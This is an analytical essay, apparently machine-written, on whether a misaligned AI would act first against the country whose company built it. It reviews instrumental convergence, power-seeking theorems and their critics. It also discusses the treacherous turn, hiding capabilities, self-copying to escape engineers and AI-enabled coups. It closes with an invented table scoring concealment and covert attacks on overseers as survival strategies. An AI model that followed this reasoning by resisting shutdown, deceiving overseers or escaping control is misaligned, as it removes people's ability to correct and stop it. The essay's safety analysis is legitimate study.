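# Would a misaligned AI turn first on the state that built it?

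## The claim, its steps and its terms

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. Most writing about such systems concerns the danger to humanity as a whole, but the claim examined here is about which country would face that danger first. On this view, it would be the state whose company built the system, because the people with the power to switch the system off live and work there. If the claim is true, a government that hurries its own companies toward more capable AI exposes its own country first. Otherwise, countries that had no say in building the system may suffer just as much.

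### Misalignment, oversight and loss of control

Suppose a company wants its customer-service chatbot to be helpful, so it trains the chatbot to earn high satisfaction ratings. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so the chatbot learns to agree. Its ratings are excellent, even when it confirms a customer's dangerous misconception. The company didn't intend this, but its training rewarded high ratings rather than helpfulness itself. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses this case to show how a goal can diverge from what its makers meant.

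A system can also go wrong when the instruction was sound but the training examples were too similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so getting the coin and going to that spot required the same moves. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

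The word "misaligned" covers a wide range of behavior. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, places at the mild end a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. Further along are models that exploit loopholes or conceal information to complete a task. At the far end would be a system with a lasting goal incompatible with human control. According to CSIS, current studies have not found such a goal in any deployed model. The claim about the developing state requires a system close to that far end, with a lasting goal and enough planning ability to account for its overseers in its plans.

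The definition also depends on whose intentions count. A system that helped its developer overthrow a government would be following orders, so it would not be misaligned in the sense used here, however bad the result.

Oversight is the ability of people to watch, correct, retrain or stop an AI system. Much of it consists of engineers reading logs, limiting what a program may access, and ending processes that misbehave. Loss of control follows when oversight fails badly enough. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it more loosely, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). Stix,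 Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, point out that the European wording includes losses of control that people later reverse.

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Asking which country would suffer most makes little sense if everyone dies, but it matters for bounded events, where some countries could fare far better than others.

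The claim about the developing state concerns only active loss of control by a power-seeking system. Loss of control is active when an AI system works around or against oversight. It can also happen passively, when people hand over more and more decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors, but then nobody is a target. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also distinguishes systems that seek power from those that are merely unpredictable. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes, including by avoiding shutdown.

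### The argument in four steps

The developing state is the state with legal authority over the organisation that trained the system.

1. A misaligned AI has reason to keep people from stopping it.
2. The people best able to stop it are its developer, the authorities of the developing state and the operators of the data centers that run it.
3. The system would therefore act against them first.
4. The developing state would therefore suffer first, and perhaps most.

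The steps seldom appear together, though some are familiar. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for step 1 in 2008. He reasoned that even a machine indifferent to its own survival has to avoid being switched off if that would keep it from reaching its goal. Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, later put the point more briefly: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Step 1 is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates this thesis in terms of power, resources and survival.

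The post *AI-enabled coups* makes a claim similar to step 3, but about human plotters. It suggests that a person who wanted to take over the world might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI, and go on from there. That person would target the leading country because it is a useful base, whereas the AI in the four-step argument would target it because its people are a danger to the system. Both motives could lead to the same first target, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

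Each step can fail while everything before it holds.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI has reason to resist being stopped. It models a robot that tries to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once and bypass the human, announce the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. Suppose the robot sees a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because a sensible human allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot therefore has reason to leave the switch alone, even if its best guess about the plan is wrong. If the robot is instead certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting. If the human also has even a 5 percent chance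 of stopping a good plan by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.5, and the robot does better to bypass the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states the same condition: a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too sure of what people want and knows them to be irrational. Step 1 therefore depends on how certain a system is about its goal as well as on what the goal is. The model is limited, since its robot is trying to serve the human from the start.

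Step 2, about who can switch the system off, can fail even if the system has strong reasons to resist. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can then recall all the copies. The developer may have no more power over a copy on a stranger's computer than any other company has, and the developer's government may have little more.

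Even if the developer does control the switch and the system has reason to fear it, step 3 holds only if the system attacks the developer first. The system might do better to behave well while the overseers are watching, or to start with somebody weaker who will not notice.

A system could act against its developer first without the developing state suffering first. It might disable one monitoring program on one company's network, which no citizen would feel, and the damage people did feel could come months later in another country. Step 4 also makes two claims, one about the order in which states suffer and one about their share of the total. The claim about share, "perhaps most", needs separate support.

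The argument needs every step to hold, so moderate confidence in each step means lower confidence in the whole. As an illustration, someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would give all four together about 41 percent. The conclusion could still be true if a step failed, since the developing state might suffer most for a different reason, such as its hospitals and banks relying on the system more than anyone else's.

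### Obstacle, target and victim

The argument moves quickly from who could stop the system to whom it would attack, and then to who would be hurt, but these can be different parties. The first obstacle is the actor with the most immediate power to stop the system. The first target is the actor the system acts against first. Concentration of harm is one state's share of the total damage, whenever that damage occurs.

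In a hypothetical case, a Canadian company trains an AI system and runs it in a data center outside Montreal. The company's engineers can halt the system within minutes, so the first obstacle is in Canada. The system has acquired a goal that nobody gave it, but it does nothing unusual in Montreal because that would alert the engineers. Instead, it breaks into a small web-hosting firm in Portugal and starts copies of itself on the firm's machines. These copies are a rogue deployment, meaning AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The Portuguese firm is the first target, and it loses some computing time. To keep investigators busy, the copies then release malware that spreads worldwide. Most countries clear it up in a day or two. In Kenya, it gets into the mobile-payment network that many households depend on, wages stop arriving, and the repair takes weeks. Kenya suffers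 most of the harm, although it neither built the system nor was an obstacle to it.

The case is invented and is no evidence that this outcome is likelier than one in which Canada is obstacle, target and victim at once. But it shows that the country hit first may not be the one hit hardest, since Portugal was hit first and suffered little harm. A country's capacity to recover can matter as much as when it is hit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that one reason to watch for early signs of loss of control is the risk of disproportionate harm to the communities least equipped to recover.

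### The developer's country and the server's country

If the servers move to Norway and the company stays in Montreal, Canada is still the developing state, but Norway becomes the hosting state, the one where the data center running the system stands. Canadian authorities can order the company to shut the system down, and the company's engineers can do so remotely. Norwegian authorities did not oversee the system's training and may know little about it, but their police can enter the data center and have the power cut.

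Either Canada or Norway could be the first obstacle, depending on the circumstances. While the engineers can still connect remotely, it is probably Canada, because they can send a command faster than police can arrive. If the system has locked the engineers out, it is Norway, where people can still cut the power. Step 3 then applies to Norway and no longer supports the conclusion that the developing state would suffer first. If a company rents its computing from a foreign cloud provider, the government with authority over that provider is another possible obstacle.

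Theft separates the developing state from the hosting state more sharply. In one scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of whether the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats to national security, an American developer wants to pause work on a powerful model for at least a few months because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign power steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful systems, which may escape control. The United States is the developing state of the stolen model, but it has no lawful way to enter the building where the copy runs. For the new systems, the foreign power is both the developing state and the hosting state.

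### What kind of evidence bears on each step

Theory and laboratory experiments bear mainly on step 1. Theory identifies the assumptions under which a system would have reason to resist shutdown, and experiments test whether existing models do. According to CSIS, researchers give a model a goal and some tools, then introduce a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. These stress tests are weaker evidence for step 3. If the only person the model can act against is the one about to switch it off, the experiment can show that the model acts against its overseer, but not that it would choose the overseer over other targets.

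Step 2 is a question about people, law and machinery, including court powers, contracts, the location of chips and the time it takes to halt a data center. Assessing these factors doesn't require any view about what an AI system is trying to do.

The most direct evidence about the choice of target in step 3 would be a record of what AI systems reached first when they went outside their limits. The incidents of 2026 provide a little of this, including the one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calls a warning shot. The rest of the evidence is reasoning about strategy, which can show that a choice would make sense for a system but not how often real systems would make it.

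Step 4 has the least support because nobody has yet seen a loss of control on the scale it describes. Written scenarios and crisis exercises can trace how damage might spread from one country to another, but the people who design them choose where it starts. Figures on how heavily each country relies on AI, and how fast it could restore essential services, can help estimate its share of the harm but do not establish the order in which countries would be harmed. Official statements are evidence of what governments expect and whether they would be ready to use the powers described in step 2.

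## Why a misaligned system might seek power, and how far the theory reaches

Omohundro argued for step 1, that a misaligned AI has reason to keep people from stopping it, with the example of a robot built only to play good chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so because it can't play while switched off, and extra resources would help it play better. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the part about staying on.

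### From the chess robot to six premises

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the example into the general thesis of instrumental convergence. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. But he thinks such systems would still be somewhat predictable, because their instrumental goals would be much alike. Some instrumental goals would help agents that want very different things and face very different circumstances, and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". These include staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better,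 and acquiring technology and resources.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill out their tax returns without any drive to do so, because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. An AI system could likewise avoid shutdown because being shut down would get in the way of its other goals.

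Bostrom argues that software has more reason to preserve its goals than to survive. If a program can copy itself, its pursuit of a goal ends only if every copy stops or someone changes the goal. So a system might let engineers switch off one machine if a copy with the same goal was already running elsewhere, but still resist an update that would change that goal.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built the thesis into a longer argument. Its six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each is conditional on the ones before it.

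1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
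4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5 percent, then raised the estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Instrumental convergence mainly supports premises 3 and 4. It also separates this danger from an ordinary industrial accident. Contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, as Carlsmith notes, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

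The claim about the developing state requires much less than all six premises. A system that disables one monitoring program so that it can keep running has already resisted its overseers, even if it never comes close to meeting premise 5. But the premises support the claim only weakly, because they treat humanity as a single party and don't refer to any country.

### A theorem about keeping options open

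Bostrom and Omohundro argued from examples and general reasoning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for a simplified kind of agent.

Turner and colleagues model the agent's world as a set of situations, called states (not in the sense of countries). In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, either for certain or with some probability. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most reward over time. The rewards represent the agent's goal, and the states and actions form a map of its world. The researchers hold the map fixed, vary the rewards, and look for what the optimal policies have in common.

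In a simple example, an agent starts at a junction with two actions. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C, and the agent can enter any of them and stay for good. The agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, so the reward it gets in the corridor doesn't matter. The best policy is to go to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. If each is equally likely to have the highest reward, the best policy avoids shutdown in three cases out of four.

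The theorem doesn't need the assumption that all four are equally likely. Four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The 10 goes to shutdown in six of them and to one of the rooms in the other 18. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among the rearranged reward functions, and on this map staying on wins by 18 to 6 for any four different rewards.

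The proof swaps rewards between end states. In any deal that gives the 10 to shutdown, exchange shutdown's reward with room A's, and the new deal favors staying on. Swapping with room B or room C has the same effect, so each deal that favors shutdown has three counterparts that favor a room. With only one room, equal numbers of deals would favor shutdown and staying on. More generally, if one set of end states contains a copy of another, any reward function that favors the smaller set can be rearranged into one that favors the larger. Among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many therefore favor the larger set as the smaller.

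Larger maps can make the result more lopsided. In the video game Pac-Man, if a ghost catches the player, only one ending is possible, while staying alive leaves thousands open. Turner and colleagues show that most rearrangements of the rewards favor staying alive, though most of these rearrangements look nothing like the game's real scoring.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" measures an agent's power in a given state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. By this measure, an agent has more power when it has more outcomes to choose from. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in shutdown can expect a reward of 1/2, one that can pick the better of two end states can expect 2/3, and one that can pick the best of three can expect 3/4.

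Several of the theorem's conditions matter for real systems. The tendency to avoid shutdown holds for agents that give the distant future a lot of weight. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares shutdown with the corridor, not with the rooms beyond it, and if the rewards are random it is equally likely to prefer either. The theorem covers only optimal policies on finite maps, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, which makes some rearrangements of the rewards more likely than others.

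*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) summarises two attempts to loosen these conditions. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to a wider class of decision rules. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to how developers make AI systems, but the argument is still theoretical and assumes that the trained agent has acquired such a goal.

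### A useful means and a pursued one

Bostrom's statement of the thesis makes one claim about what would help an agent and another about what the agent will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow denies that the second follows from the first. Being a billionaire might well help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt might fail.

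An AI system facing shutdown could be in a similar position. Suppose, for illustration, that staying on is worth 10 to its goal. Accepting shutdown is worth 4, because a successor will do part of the work, and a failed attempt to resist is worth 0, because the engineers will then abandon the project. Resisting is the better choice only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of success. Staying on would be useful to the system whatever the odds, but below 40 percent the system has no reason to resist.

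*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) draws the same distinction between showing that power would help with many goals and showing that many agents will seek it. It adds that Carlsmith's argument requires a stronger claim than either, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad, also a philosopher, writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise have several goals and be unwilling to sacrifice all the others to one.

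Thorstad also does not think that misalignment alone makes a system dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He accepts that training can produce wrong goals, but doubts they will be so wrong that a system would sacrifice humanity to achieve them. Russell, the computer scientist, had imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumors in order to run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand instructions better than the systems in the older examples. It is weaker evidence about how they would act, because a model that describes the right choice in conversation may not make it when it has tools and a task to finish.

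Thorstad's most interesting objection is to the theorem itself. Suppose developers replace shutdown with what he calls Dreamland, a set of many states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If a Dreamland of nine states is added to the small map alongside the three rooms, nine of the 12 end states are in Dreamland. The counting that predicted the agent would avoid shutdown in three cases out of four now predicts that it will enter Dreamland just as often.

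If that prediction is right, developers can easily manage a troublesome agent by offering it Dreamland instead of shutdown. If it is wrong, that is probably because a capable agent would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep and one way of being off. But then the number of end states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original result is a much weaker prediction.

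Thorstad also questions why rearranged rewards should matter, since an agent acts on the rewards it has. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that possibility doesn't make him at all likely to rob anyone. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favor crime, yet he is no more dangerous than before. The rearrangements would be informative if training could easily have produced any of them. Thorstad sees little reason to believe this about a capable system that learned from reasonably good data.

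Gallow is more generous to the thesis. He grants that an AI's desires might be drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what a perfectly rational agent, whom he names Sia, would then do. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to choose either, because for every set of desires that favors one act, there is another that favors the other.

When Sia has more options, or a series of choices, she is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep her desires as they are, and acts that lead to more choices later. The last bias is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. But Gallow finds no bias toward survival as such, and he illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin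 with pulling the trigger, so a Sia with random desires who commits to a plan will probably pull it. Similarly, the agent on the small map avoids shutdown only because the rooms lie in the other direction.

Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, a person picking a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

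The bias toward keeping one's desires bears most directly on oversight, because overseers can retrain a system as well as stop it. Suppose that Sia will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. With her present desires she will take whichever she now prefers, but if someone changes her desires she will take *a*. If she cares only about the prizes, she never gains by allowing the change, because it makes no difference when she now prefers *a* and leaves her worse off when she now prefers *b*. If she also cares about whether her desires change, keeping them lets her choose between two outcomes, while changing them leaves her with a third. If all three are equally likely to be the best, keeping her desires is better in two cases out of three. Gallow, whose paper mostly argues against instrumental convergence, accepts that such an agent might not let people shut it down in order to change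 its desires.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even that in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A reader of their summary on LessWrong, an online forum, replied that developers may well build systems that judge the future by the values they have now, since people are roughly like that and current AI systems seem a little like it too. The reply does not address the argument about rationality, but its prediction about what people will build matters more for step 1.

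### Resisting shutdown without wanting the world

Much of this criticism concerns power on a global scale. It is weaker against the claim that a system would resist shutdown, because the chess robot needs to stay on even though it has no use for a government. Thorstad himself treats resistance to shutdown as a separate claim from the pursuit of catastrophic power.

Clark's argument for this narrower claim applies to any goal that requires the system to keep running for some time. If people can stop the system before it finishes, its expected success is lower. Because this holds for each such goal separately, the argument doesn't assume that most goals are like that or that training picks goals at random. Clark concedes that the argument establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't predict that the system will resist. It doesn't establish how strong the incentive is, and the system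 may have no worthwhile way to resist.

The incentive applies only to a system that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Clark agrees with the result of the off-switch game, that a robot unsure of its goal does better to leave the switch alone. The incentive also depends on the length of the task. In one of Gallow's examples, a Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk, and once she has delivered it she has nothing left to protect.

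Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a different argument that survival is a common instrumental goal. An agent that stays on can usually bring about whatever shutdown would have brought about by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. An agent with an unknown goal is therefore more likely than not to choose to stay on. The argument doesn't depend on counting end states, so Dreamland is no objection to it. But it assumes that the agent can choose either option without risk or sacrifice. Tarsney shows that some agents would also accept a small enough risk to keep their options, but he leaves open how an agent would choose when resistance is unlikely to succeed and failure would leave it much worse off. A real system under close supervision would probably face that choice.

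Tarsney is less confident about power in general, because there is often no fact about which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it is certain of a good result instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody can predict which position an agent would seek without knowing something about its goal.

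The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents with most goals would be tempted by it, unless seeking it meant great risk or sacrifice or they already expected to do very well without it. In a world with many strong governments and companies, where no agent can hope for such power, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what a system will do. The first misaligned system to resist its overseers might well exist in such a world. If so, the theory gives better grounds for expecting it to avoid shutdown than to try to take over a country.

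In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) address training, which Thorstad says the theorem leaves out. Developers can reward only a measurable substitute for what they want, as with the chatbot that learned to agree with its users, and training harder on that substitute can move a system further from what they intended. Maier and colleagues argue that strong training also favors whatever keeps a system running and hard to modify, because interruptions and restrictions cut off ways of scoring well. If so, training itself would produce resistance to control, and the argument would not depend on goals being drawn at random.

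This is closer to how companies build AI systems, though the part about resistance is an argument about tendencies, not a measurement. How strongly training pushes a system to resist must depend on whether interruptions reduce its reward during training, and on whether developers notice and penalise resistance. Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can identify in advance the point where further training becomes dangerous. That is a reason for caution, but it also means their argument cannot show that any particular system has passed that point.

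Step 1 therefore holds in a limited form. A misaligned system with a settled goal and a long task has some reason to keep people from stopping or retraining it. Whether it acts on that reason depends on its chances of success, the consequences of failure and what else it values. The theory doesn't specify any of these.

### Nobody else on the map

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on his website, Omohundro describes a chess robot that a roboticist tries to unplug. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, because its chess goal gives it no reason to avoid murder. The story resembles the argument about the developing state, in that the builder is both the first obstacle and the first target, but the roboticist is the only other person in it, so the robot has nobody else to act against.

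The model behind Turner and colleagues' theorem contains no people, not even a roboticist to shut the agent down. Shutdown is a position the agent can move to, and the agent avoids it by moving elsewhere. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they have no formal account of when or why seeking power would disempower anyone else.

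Tarsney leaves the same question open, and uses a pizza order to show why the answer isn't obvious. In a group of deferential friends, everyone will accept whatever toppings anyone else suggests, so each friend has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. A misaligned AI and its engineers may well be in that position, so some conflict between them is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the AI would act against the engineers first.

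Suppose the three rooms on the small map stand for three ways of staying in operation. In room A, the system has disabled its developer's monitoring. In room B, it has copied itself to a stranger's server in another country. In room C, it has behaved so well that nobody thinks of shutting it down. Staying in operation is best in 18 of the 24 deals, but those 18 are split evenly, six to each room, and only room A involves an attack on the developer.

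## Whether the nearest obstacle would be attacked first

Under step 3, a misaligned system would choose room A, the attack on its developer. Testing that prediction requires some idea of who is likely to stop the system, how an attack would change its chance of being stopped, and what it could do instead.

### The case for striking close to home

A misaligned AI already runs on machines that its developer or owner controls, so these may be the easiest for it to reach. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), a post by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compares a misaligned AI used in war to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. If told to hack an enemy's servers, the AI might hack its owner's instead, because that is the most convenient way to seize control of its reward function.

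The example depends on the system caring about its reward. Such a system has reason to go wherever a computer calculates that reward, which is probably on its owner's network. A system that cares about building power plants has no such reason. The missile comparison is also weaker than step 3. According to the post, the people who build the missile are "just as likely to get hurt as their opponents", which means both sides are in equal danger, not that the builder's country comes first. The post warns American officials against racing China with unreliable systems, and it gives no evidence about which servers a system would choose.

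Time pressure is another reason for a misaligned AI to act against its developer. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a new superintelligence that wants to prevent people from building another, because it might have to share resources with a competitor or might not survive one. It doesn't control when people will succeed, so it may have to act before it is ready. Its developer already has the staff, code and chips, and could well be the first to build a competitor.

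But Yudkowsky and Soares also count other projects as threats, and some of those may be abroad. If a Chinese company were two months from finishing a stronger model and the system's American developer were a year from finishing one, the system would have more reason to act against China than against the United States.

### Seizing the leading country

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has remarked that a would-be world ruler might do best to start with the leading AI country. He gives the reason in *AI-enabled coups*, which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Very rapid AI progress might make one country far stronger than all the others, so whoever seized that country could end up controlling the rest. In 2025 the three named the United States as the leading country, with China as a possible successor.

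According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, once AI can do the work that people do, growth may keep accelerating, and an early lead could widen until one country produces more than 99 percent of the world's output. The strongest objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology, and Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could pull away only if it tried to stop them. A misaligned AI would therefore gain much more from taking over the leading country if that country had pulled away than if others had kept up.

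Davidson's remark is about human plotters. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on an AI safety podcast, he explains military coups using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to kill one another, and they want to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and rely on nobody contradicting them. A tenth of the army can prevail over a majority that prefers the old government, as long as people in that majority don't know how many others agree with them.

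This method depends on publicity, which would probably be disastrous for a misaligned AI. Soldiers may accept a general as the new head of state because they expect other soldiers to do the same. They seem much less likely to expect this for a program that had escaped its engineers, and the announcement would alert every other government. The system might avoid the problem by acting through a human leader, or by gaining control of military robots, which don't need persuading. But the second option would work only if armed forces had already replaced many soldiers with machines.

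Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have been fairly robust to military coups but less so to executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. The equivalent for AI would be passive loss of control, which might well happen first in the state that built the AI but would not involve an attack.

Human plotters also want to keep what they seize. The leading country's data centers, companies and armed forces are useful to them, so they have reason to leave these intact. The country's citizens would lose their say in government but might keep their electricity and hospitals. Davidson's remark therefore supports the claim that the leading country would be the first target, but it doesn't show that most of the physical harm would fall there.

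The parallel between a human coup and an AI takeover is closest when a human plotter and a misaligned AI are both involved. *AI-enabled coups* describes a leader who seizes power using AI systems that only appear to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. The state that built the AI would then be the first target because a person had chosen it, even if the systems would have chosen differently on their own.

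### Four responses to a nearby obstacle

A system whose engineers could stop it tomorrow might fight them, hide its aims, keep serving them while their trust grows, or leave.

Open conflict removes the obstacle immediately if it works, but it also reveals that the system is misaligned. In a later essay than the one with the six premises, Carlsmith compares this kind of choice to that of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She would have an even chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how much she likes her present life.

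Step 3 adds a condition to Carlsmith's comparison. Attacking the developer has to be better for the system than behaving well, and also better than every other way of misbehaving.

An AI that conceals its goals avoids an immediate fight. Bostrom describes this in an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his story, driverless cars have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and military robots cause less unintended damage. People conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a far more advanced system in a closed environment, see only good behavior, and let it out. The system cooperated only while it was too weak to do otherwise, and once it is strong enough it pursues its own goals, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

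The treacherous turn, often part of the case for fearing AI, counts against step 3. The system leaves the developer alone while the developer can still stop it. In Bostrom's account, by the time the system acts, neither its sponsor nor anyone else can resist. The developer might still suffer first, but because it is close by rather than because it could stop the system.

Bostrom also notes that a system might let its engineers shut it down, instead of acting against this first obstacle, if it expected them to build a successor with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers thought they had learned something and trusted the next system more.

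Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to show when an AI system has reason to hide its abilities. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems are not too common. A capable system then does better to appear weak if it loses less by hiding than it expects to gain by continuing to run, given the chance that a test exposes it. If tests catch half of all attempts, for instance, the loss from hiding must be less than half the value of continuing. The result also holds for well-intentioned systems that value continuing. Overseers who discovered that a system had hidden its abilities would therefore not know whether it was misaligned.

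Continuing to serve the developer may involve little active deception. The system does its work well, and people give it more access and check it less often. The developer becomes less able to stop the system, even though the system has done nothing against it. The disadvantage for the system is that this takes time, and engineers may retrain or replace it in the meantime. From outside, such a system looks the same as one that is simply doing its job, so good behavior alone is weak evidence of what a system would do with more freedom.

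An AI could get beyond its engineers' reach by copying itself to computers they don't control. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that people might rewrite or shut down at any moment "urgently wants to be somewhere else". They expect it to avoid alarming anyone until a copy is running out of its overseers' sight, and to keep hiding evidence that might lead a state to intervene until people can no longer interfere. On this account, the first target could be whoever owns the computers the copy moves to, in whatever country. Yudkowsky and Soares base their expectations on imagining themselves in the AI's place, so these are judgments about what would be good strategy for a superintelligence. A less capable system might have nowhere suitable to go, or might get caught on the way.

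### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a misaligned system's goal is to stay in operation for a year, and three parties might stop it. Its developer has a 30 percent chance of doing so, the government of the country where it runs has a 10 percent chance, and a foreign rival has a 2 percent chance. These chances are independent. If the system does nothing, its probability of surviving is the probability that all three fail, which is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.62.

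Concealment cuts the developer's chance of stopping the system from 30 to 10 percent. An open attack on the developer works half the time, and if it fails, the developer shuts the system down. The attack also alerts the host government and the rival, raising their chances to 60 and 20 percent respectively. In the last row of the table, the attack works 95 percent of the time and alerts nobody.

| Response | Developer doesn't stop it | Host government doesn't stop it | Rival doesn't stop it | System survives |
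|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Conceal its aims | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Attack openly | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Attack without alerting anyone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

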